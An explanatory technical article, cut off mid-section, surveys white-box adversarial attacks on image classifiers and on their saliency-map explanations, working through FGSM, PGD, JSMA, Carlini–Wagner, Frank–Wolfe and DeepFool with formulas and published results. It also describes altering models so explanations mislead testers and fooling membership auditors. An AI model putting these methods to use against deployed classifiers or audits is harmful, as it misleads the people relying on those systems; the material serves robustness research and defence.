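# White-box adversarial attacks on neural networks and on their explanations

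## What do "white-box attack" and "saliency map" mean?

In a white-box attack on a neural network, the attacker has access to the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). With these, the attacker can calculate which small changes to an input will cause the network to make a mistake. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, meant to show which pixels mattered for the network's decision. White-box attacks come from security research and saliency maps from explainable AI, but both use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input.

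Attacks of this general kind are older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, cites 2004 work on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters, and two groups who in 2013 independently used gradients to find inputs that fool a model. Those attacks changed predictions, and from 2017 researchers used the same technique to attack saliency maps and other explanations.

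### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function. Its input is an image written as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Call the list $x$ and its length $d$; a colour image 224 pixels on each side has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$. The output is one number per class, the class score or logit $S_c(x)$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

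$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the class saliency map. It used raw scores rather than probabilities, because the probability of "dog" can rise merely when the score for "cat" falls.

Training also uses a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many images (1.2 million, in 1,000 classes, for the network of Simonyan and colleagues).

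To compute the input gradient, we hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the image. This gives $d$ numbers, each the rate at which the score or the loss would change if that one pixel value rose slightly. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the gradient with respect to the weights, so anyone who can train a network can also compute input gradients. For a single image and class, this takes only one backward pass.

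### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, $\delta = x' - x$, where $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines $x'$ as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget. This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, so a picture of a dog still shows a dog. Many papers also require that the model classified $x$ correctly, while others count any change in the predicted class.

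The distance is usually a norm, and three are common. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$ means that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Take an image of four grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and two ways of disturbing it:

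| Norm | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | δ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.25 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows only the second perturbation, while an ℓ0 budget of three pixels allows only the first. Any ℓ2 budget allows both or neither. A value of $\epsilon$ is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified.

An attacker can pose the problem in two ways. One is to fix the budget and do as much damage as possible within it:

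$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The other is to look for the minimal perturbation, the smallest $\|\delta\|$ that alters the predicted class. Averaged over many inputs, either quantity serves as a measure of robustness. But Carlini and colleagues point out that both are usually intractable to compute exactly, so attacks only approximate them. A successful attack proves that a bad input exists within the budget. A failed one proves very little, since a better search might have found something.

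Norms also only roughly capture the constraints on real attackers. Someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change, as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the norms because a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. However, a model that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size may still be fooled by a rotation or a sticker.

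Attacks also differ in what counts as success. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where $C(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ is the correct one, an untargeted attack succeeds if $C(x') \ne y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x') = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a class the attacker chose beforehand. With 1,000 classes, 999 predictions count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack.

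### What the attacker wants, can alter and knows

A threat model describes an assumed attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. For example, the attacker might want the network to output any wrong label, be able to change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and know the network's weights. Without a threat model, a claim that a network is "robust" is hard to test because it is unclear which experiment would refute it.

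*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes an attacker's capability, which is what they can alter, from their knowledge, which is what they have access to. "White-box" describes the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights but can't necessarily change them, and most attacks on inputs only require reading them.

NIST defines white-box access broadly in one place, to include the training data and training settings, and narrowly in another, as only the architecture and parameters. The narrower version is enough to compute gradients, because the architecture and parameters determine the network's output on every input, and so all the derivatives of that output. The attacker can compute exactly the scores, the hidden-unit activations, the input gradient, and any explanation that others might derive from the model.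 If the explanation is itself a differentiable function of the input, the attacker can differentiate it too, which an attack on a saliency map requires. The attacker does all this on their own machine, with no limit on attempts and no operator monitoring the queries.

Partial access, or "gray-box" access, covers attackers with different abilities. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights cannot compute the target's gradient, and has to train a similar network, attack it, and hope the result also works on the target (a transfer attack). NIST also classes an attacker who has the weights but not the training data as gray-box, but this attacker can compute every gradient exactly and is effectively a white-box attacker for the attacks discussed here.

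With black-box access the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, nothing more. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can still estimate the input gradient by nudging one number at a time and watching the score:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S_c(x + h e_i) - S_c(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ marks the $i$-th entry. The naive method takes $d + 1$ queries, or 150,529 for the image above, while a white-box attacker needs one backward pass. If the system returns only a label, each query shows only which side of a decision boundary the input lies on. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a still weaker "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model and can compute only on substitutes.

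### How attribution methods work

A person can understand some models, such as small decision trees, by reading them. For deep networks, people use post-hoc explanation, a separate calculation on a trained model that accounts for one prediction at a time. Noppel and Wressnegger note in *SoK* that, because the calculation is separate, the explanation can diverge from what the model computes, and an adversary can exploit the gap. The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to the prediction. For an image, a saliency map shows these numbers as a heat map.

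Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from the simplest case. If the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. So the simple gradient attribution is

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

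To make the map, they took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. They also interpreted bright pixels as those where the smallest change affects the score most, which is the information an attacker wants.

The gradient can mislead because it describes only how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no importance, although the output depends only on $x$.

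Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. In the flat region, the estimate is still zero ($2 \times 0$).

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the trouble by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (here a neutral input such as a black image, not an adversarial one) to the actual input:

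$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which equals the change in output between baseline and input. The attributions always sum to this change, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

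The answer depends on the baseline, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ of the credit with baseline (0, 0), while the second feature gets all of it with baseline (1, 0), and neither result is an error.

Six other methods come up often in the literature on attacks.

- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each unit in proportion to what the inputs contributed. For networks with piecewise-linear units, and with bias terms included in the division, the basic rule reduces to gradient × input, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed.
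- **DeepLIFT** works with the difference between each unit's activity and its activity on a reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, wanted to avoid sudden jumps: for a unit with output $\max(0,\, x - 10)$, gradient × input leaps from 0 to just over 10 as $x$ passes 10, while the output has barely left zero.
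- **Grad-CAM** takes the gradient of the class score at the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps a rough spatial layout. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses it to weight that layer's feature maps, which gives a coarse map of regions.
- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) presents it as an add-on to any gradient-based method.
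- **LIME** alters the input in many ways, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model, typically linear, to them. The coefficients are the attribution.
- **SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a feature's credit is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which one could add the features. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations, so practical versions sample.

The methods differ in what they require of the model, which matters for anyone asking who can run them and who can attack them.

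| Method | What it needs from the model | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | internals | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | internals | 20 to 300 gradients |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | internals, including hidden activity | one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | internals, down to the last convolutional layer | one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | internals | one backward pass per noisy copy |
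| LIME | outputs only | many queries |
| SHAP (the general-purpose KernelSHAP) | outputs only | many queries |

Some authors call explanation methods that need access to a model's internals "white-box explanations". An attacker who sees these explanations doesn't necessarily have the same access. For example, a bank could show its customers gradient maps while keeping the model's weights secret.

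No one has a correct map to compare any of these against. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not devise an experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. The methods' results also differ without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

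### Two targets, and two things to alter

Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks by their effect on the prediction and the explanation. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction without regard to the explanation. An explanation attack may change the explanation and keep the prediction, change the prediction and keep the explanation so that nothing looks wrong, or change both.

The attacker can also choose what to tamper with. Write $g(f, x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, changing the input while keeping the prediction means

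$$x \to x': \quad g(f, x') \neq g(f, x), \quad f(x') \approx f(x)$$

and changing the model, by altering its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, means

$$f_\theta \to f_{\theta'}: \quad g(f_{\theta'}, x) \neq g(f_\theta, x), \quad f_{\theta'}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for all } x \text{ in the data}$$

The second route, model manipulation, requires an attacker who can change the weights as well as read them. The attacker has to get the altered model through testing before deployment, rather than make an altered image look like the original to a viewer. The altered model must therefore either keep about the same accuracy on the test set or reproduce the original model's answers, including its mistakes.

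## How does knowledge of the gradient let an attacker change a prediction?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked a target class $t$ and searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to it:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The second condition keeps every pixel value valid. The first is the hard one, because the predicted class $C$ stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

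$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\| + L(x + \delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss is now the one for the target class, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If $c$ is too large, the best solution barely changes the image and misses the target, while if $c$ is too small, it reaches the target with more distortion than it needs. So they solved the problem for different values of $c$, looking for the one that gave the smallest successful change. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates how the function curves from the gradients at successive steps. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a network's loss has many dips, so the result is an approximation.

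Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network, although most people had assumed that a network which classifies an image correctly would also classify very similar images correctly. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Networks with other architectures or other training data also misclassified many of the same altered images, which was unexpected because the changes were so finely tuned.

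The search was slow because every value of $c$ needed a fresh optimisation, and every step of each optimisation needed a gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that nobody could yet train large networks on such examples because the search took so much computation.

### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for adversarial examples that also led to a far cheaper attack. Suppose that the score is linear, $S(x) = w^T x$. A perturbation then changes it by

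$$w^T \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \delta_i$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$, each entry $\delta_i$ can add at most $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the sum, which it does when $\delta_i = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$. If the weights have an average absolute value of $m$, the total change is $\epsilon m d$, which grows with the number of pixels $d$ even though the budget per pixel stays fixed.

If a model has 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and we change each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10$. In a softmax, a gain of 10 in one class score multiplies that class's odds against any other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If we choose the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is only $0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$. Knowing the signs of the weights therefore makes the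 change about 100 times larger here, and the factor grows with more inputs. This also explains the odd result with random noise.

For a deep network, the input gradient stands in for $w$, as it does in a saliency map. Using the gradient of the loss gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

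On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, this single step gave a softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network with piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. The method is exact for logistic regression because the model is linear up to its final squashing function. When a logistic regression model had to tell 3s from 7s, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

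This linear explanation is wrong if taken literally, although *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as "currently generally accepted". A network with piecewise-linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear only inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did.

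But a function can cross many regions and still change at a nearly steady rate if its slope shifts only a little at each border. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the target class score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The linear argument holds up as an approximation over short distances, which is all an attacker with a small budget needs. With a larger budget, the gradient at the starting point becomes a worse guide to the rest of the path.

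### Many small steps instead of one

An attacker can take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used steps of one unit on the 0–255 pixel scale and clipped the image after each step so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. They took 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$.

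They also wanted the network to make more striking mistakes. An untargeted attack on ImageNet, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes, may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Their targeted variant therefore lowered the loss for the class the network considered least likely, so that the network might mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception v3, a standard image classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One-step FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy hardly fell further until $\epsilon$ reached 32. It was almost zero at 128, but that much noise also made the images unrecognizable to people. The iterated attacks caused errors more often with finer changes, and the least-likely-class variant made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

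Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same loop as a standard optimisation method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a random start. The attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a random point $x^0$ within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take a step of size $\alpha$ along its signs.
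3. If the step has left the allowed set, project, which means moving to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. With an ℓ∞ budget, projecting is just clipping. If a pixel started at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 gets cut back to 0.53. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 out of 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can travel from its original value to the edge.

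Against an ordinary MNIST network the extra work is hardly necessary, since FGSM alone cut the accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The difference shows on a network that has learned from adversarial examples during training:

| Attack on the hardened MNIST network | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
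| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Anyone who tested this network with FGSM alone would have put its error rate at 4.4%, when it was at least 10.7%.

To investigate whether another attack using only gradients could do much better than PGD, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss than PGD does. The experiment covered a handful of images from two small datasets, and they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Gradient search would rarely find such points, though another kind of search might.

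### Changing only a few pixels

FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. This approach suits inputs such as malware files better, because most of their features are hard to change. JSMA chooses which pixels to change using a saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues had introduced as a way to inspect networks.

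It starts from the Jacobian, a table that holds the gradient of every class output with respect to every pixel. For a target class $t$, a useful pixel is one whose increase raises the output for $t$ and lowers the other outputs taken together. The attack gives each pixel $i$ the value

$$A_i = \frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

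if the first factor is positive and the sum is negative, and zero otherwise.

Few pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the others combined, so it narrowly fails the second test. Another has −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, pass both tests and give the pair a score of 26.55. The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and picks another pair. It stops when the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

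Papernot and colleagues tried to make a network classify each of 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. They succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts. A successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average and took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

The changes were visible, so they also asked people to read the digits. Participants correctly named about 95% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels altered.

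The pair search also limits the method. An ImageNet picture at Inception's input size has 268,203 pixel values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that comparing all pairs takes about $2^{36}$ operations per step. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet, and without the pair search its success rate fell sharply.

### A more careful search for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, the smallest change that produces a chosen class. Their immediate aim was to show that a promising defence did not work. For ℓ2 distance, they minimised

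$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

with

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} S_i(x') - S_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The function $f$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and from then on the optimiser only makes the change smaller. With a larger $\kappa$, the target class has to lead by a wider margin, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence. The constant $c$ now multiplies the second term, so a larger $c$ gives more weight to reaching the target class and less to keeping the change small, the reverse of its role in the 2013 formula.

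The important choice was to build $f$ from class scores instead of probabilities. When a network is confident, the softmax is almost flat, so the target's probability stays close to zero and barely responds to small changes in the image. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the end, and the optimiser moves quickly toward the target class without keeping the distance small.

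They tried seven versions of $f$ on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded but needed about a quarter more distortion than the score-based version. Two versions that compared probabilities directly failed on more than half of the images when the target class was chosen at random.

To keep pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping, they substituted $x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh u_i + 1)$ and optimised over $u$. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every $u$ gives a valid image. They then searched for the smallest $c$ at which the attack still succeeded, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps each. This required up to 200,000 gradients per image, although 1,000 steps per round usually gave nearly the same answer.

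Gradient descent handles the other two norms badly, so each needs a modified method. For ℓ0, the attack runs the ℓ2 version, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer succeed. It therefore starts with every pixel available to change and removes them one by one, whereas JSMA starts with none and adds them. For ℓ∞, a penalty on the single largest change makes the optimiser swing back and forth between two pixels, so Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold gradually.

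Their results on ImageNet show how much the choice of target matters. Each cell gives the average ℓ∞ distance of the successful attacks and the success rate:

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

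A change of 0.004 is one level on the 0–255 scale. The crudest attack, a single gradient step, works as well as the best if any wrong class will do, but it almost never reaches a particular target class. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a much smaller advantage over iterated gradient sign than over a single step, and they somewhat overstated it. They wrote that their attacks found examples closer to the original images on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, iterated gradient sign needed a change of 0.0078 and their own attack 0.0092. The gain was clearer in ℓ2 distance, where their untargeted ImageNet examples lay at 0.32 on average, against 0.91 for DeepFool, a faster attack that treats the network as linear at each step.

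### Worst loss or smallest change

Some of these attacks keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit, while others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Mixing up the two kinds causes much confusion when attacks are compared.

| Attack | Problem | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | smallest change | ℓ2 |
| FGSM | worst loss within a budget | ℓ∞ |
| Iterated gradient sign, PGD | worst loss within a budget | ℓ∞, also ℓ2 |
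| JSMA | few changed pixels, found greedily | ℓ0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | smallest change | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has already made a mistake, and nothing in its objective rewards a smaller change. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, criticised it for ending at or near the edge of the allowed set, with large distortion. This is a drawback if the goal is to find the smallest change that fools the network, but not if the goal is to test whether the model withstands every change up to $\epsilon$.

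Results from fixed-budget and smallest-change attacks can be converted into each other. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with many budgets and recorded the smallest that worked. Conversely, if a smallest-change attack returns distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.4 for three images, a budget of 0.1 is enough to fool the model on the first two.

Recent work still uses the fixed-budget loop, sometimes for other purposes. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to lower the loss instead of raising it, so that the network became unusually confident in the correct class. They wanted to fool auditors who take high confidence as a sign that an image was in the training data. Their method combines the usual signed gradient and projection with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and a step size that shrinks along a cosine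 curve.

### Frank–Wolfe attacks, and how to compare attacks fairly

Projection is cheap for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, has no simple formula for it. Frank–Wolfe methods avoid the step altogether. Given the current gradient $g$ of the loss, they find the point $v$ within the budget that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear:

- for ℓ∞, $v = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$;
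- for ℓ2, $v = \epsilon \, g / \|g\|_2$;
- for ℓ1, $v$ puts the whole budget on the one entry where $|g_i|$ is largest, with the sign of $g_i$.

Then they move part of the way towards it:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k v, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}$$

A weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the attack doesn't need to project back onto the allowed set. Because $\gamma_0 = 1$, the first step under an ℓ∞ budget is exactly the FGSM step, and later steps correct it.

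*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares this method and several refinements with PGD, mostly under ℓ1 budgets. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-56 network and a budget of 64/255, ten Frank–Wolfe steps lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% while changing fewer than three of the 3,072 pixel values on average. Ten PGD steps changed nearly all the values but lowered accuracy only to 94.19%.

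The linear argument explains the gap, because an ℓ1 budget used entirely on the most sensitive value moves a linear score by $\epsilon \max_i |g_i|$, while the same budget spread evenly moves it by only $\epsilon$ times the average $|g_i|$. So the result may be due less to projection than to PGD steps that spread a tiny budget too thinly. Neither adding momentum to Frank–Wolfe nor letting it undo earlier bad steps clearly helped.

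In the same experiment, FGSM reduced accuracy to 20.9%, but its budget was much larger than the ℓ1 budget it appears to match. Its ℓ∞ limit of 64/255 lets each of the 3,072 values change by that much, while the ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the changes.

The second is speed. Ten Frank–Wolfe steps took about 13 milliseconds per image, and ten PGD steps took about 1.3 seconds. But FGSM, which needs one gradient and no ℓ1 projection, took 154 milliseconds, while a single Frank–Wolfe step took 1.3 milliseconds. FGSM and a single Frank–Wolfe step do almost the same arithmetic, so most of that difference probably comes from how the code ran. On a Vision Transformer, a much larger network, five steps took 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe and 2.09 seconds with PGD.

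*AttackBench* (2024) observed that each new attack is reported to outperform earlier ones, but that each paper uses its own settings and its own number of passes through the model. The benchmark gives all attacks the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and scores each by how close it comes to the best solution. It also found implementation errors that prevented many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

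## How does DeepFool find the smallest change that alters a prediction?

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds very small perturbations, but it can use tens of thousands of gradients on one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already proposed DeepFool, which needs much less computation. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, calculates where the decision boundary would lie, and moves the image there. If the predicted class hasn't changed, it repeats the process from the new point. In their experiments, it usually needed fewer than three rounds.

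### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes and a single output, $f(x) = w^T x + b$. It predicts one class where $f$ is positive and the other where $f$ is negative, so the decision boundary is the set of points where $f(x) = 0$. A perturbation $r$ (the DeepFool paper's symbol for $\delta$) reaches the boundary if $w^T r = -f(x)$. Since $w^T r$ can never be larger in size than $\|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, any such $r$ has a length of at least $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. Only a perturbation parallel to $w$ is that short:

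$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Geometrically, this is the perpendicular from $x$ to the boundary.

For example, let $f = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and start at the point (3, 4). There $f = 20$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 25$, so $r = -\tfrac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (-2.4, -3.2)$, which has length 4. The new point is (0.6, 0.8), where $f = 0$. Reaching $f = 0$ by changing only $x_2$ would take a move of 5, and by changing only $x_1$ a move of 6.67.

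The score alone does not give the distance to the boundary. Multiplying $f$ by ten raises the score at (3, 4) to 200 but does not change the boundary or $r$. A network can therefore be very confident about an image that lies close to a boundary.

### Repeating the step on a curved function

For a network, the gradient at the current point, $w_i = \nabla f(x_i)$, takes the place of $w$. Each round adds the step

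$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|w_i\|_2^2}\, w_i$$

to the current point $x_i$.

A function of one variable is enough to show how this behaves. Let $f = x^2 - 1$, with a boundary at $x = 1$, and start from $x = 2$:

| Step | Current $x$ | $f(x)$ | Slope | Next $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 1.0003 |

The points approach the boundary quickly but never cross it. This curve bends upwards, so it lies above each of its tangents, and each tangent reaches zero slightly before the curve does. DeepFool's loop ends only when the class changes, so with exact arithmetic it would run forever here.

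Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiplied the total perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$. In the example, the total after three steps is −0.9997. Multiplying by 1.02 gives −1.0197, which puts the point at 0.980, just across the boundary. Later papers have kept this value, including *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), which uses DeepFool to push data points towards a decision boundary. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the version in CleverHans, a library of attacks, also limits the number of iterations and stops when the updates become too small.

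With one variable, this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. An image has thousands of variables but there is still only one equation, $f(x) = 0$, so each linear approximation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the nearest. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. It is also a form of gradient descent in which the algorithm computes its own step size.

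Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) later proved in *SuperDeepFool* that the steps converge to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough to the starting point and the gradient nearby neither changes too fast nor becomes too small. This point need not be the nearest one on the boundary.

### More than two classes

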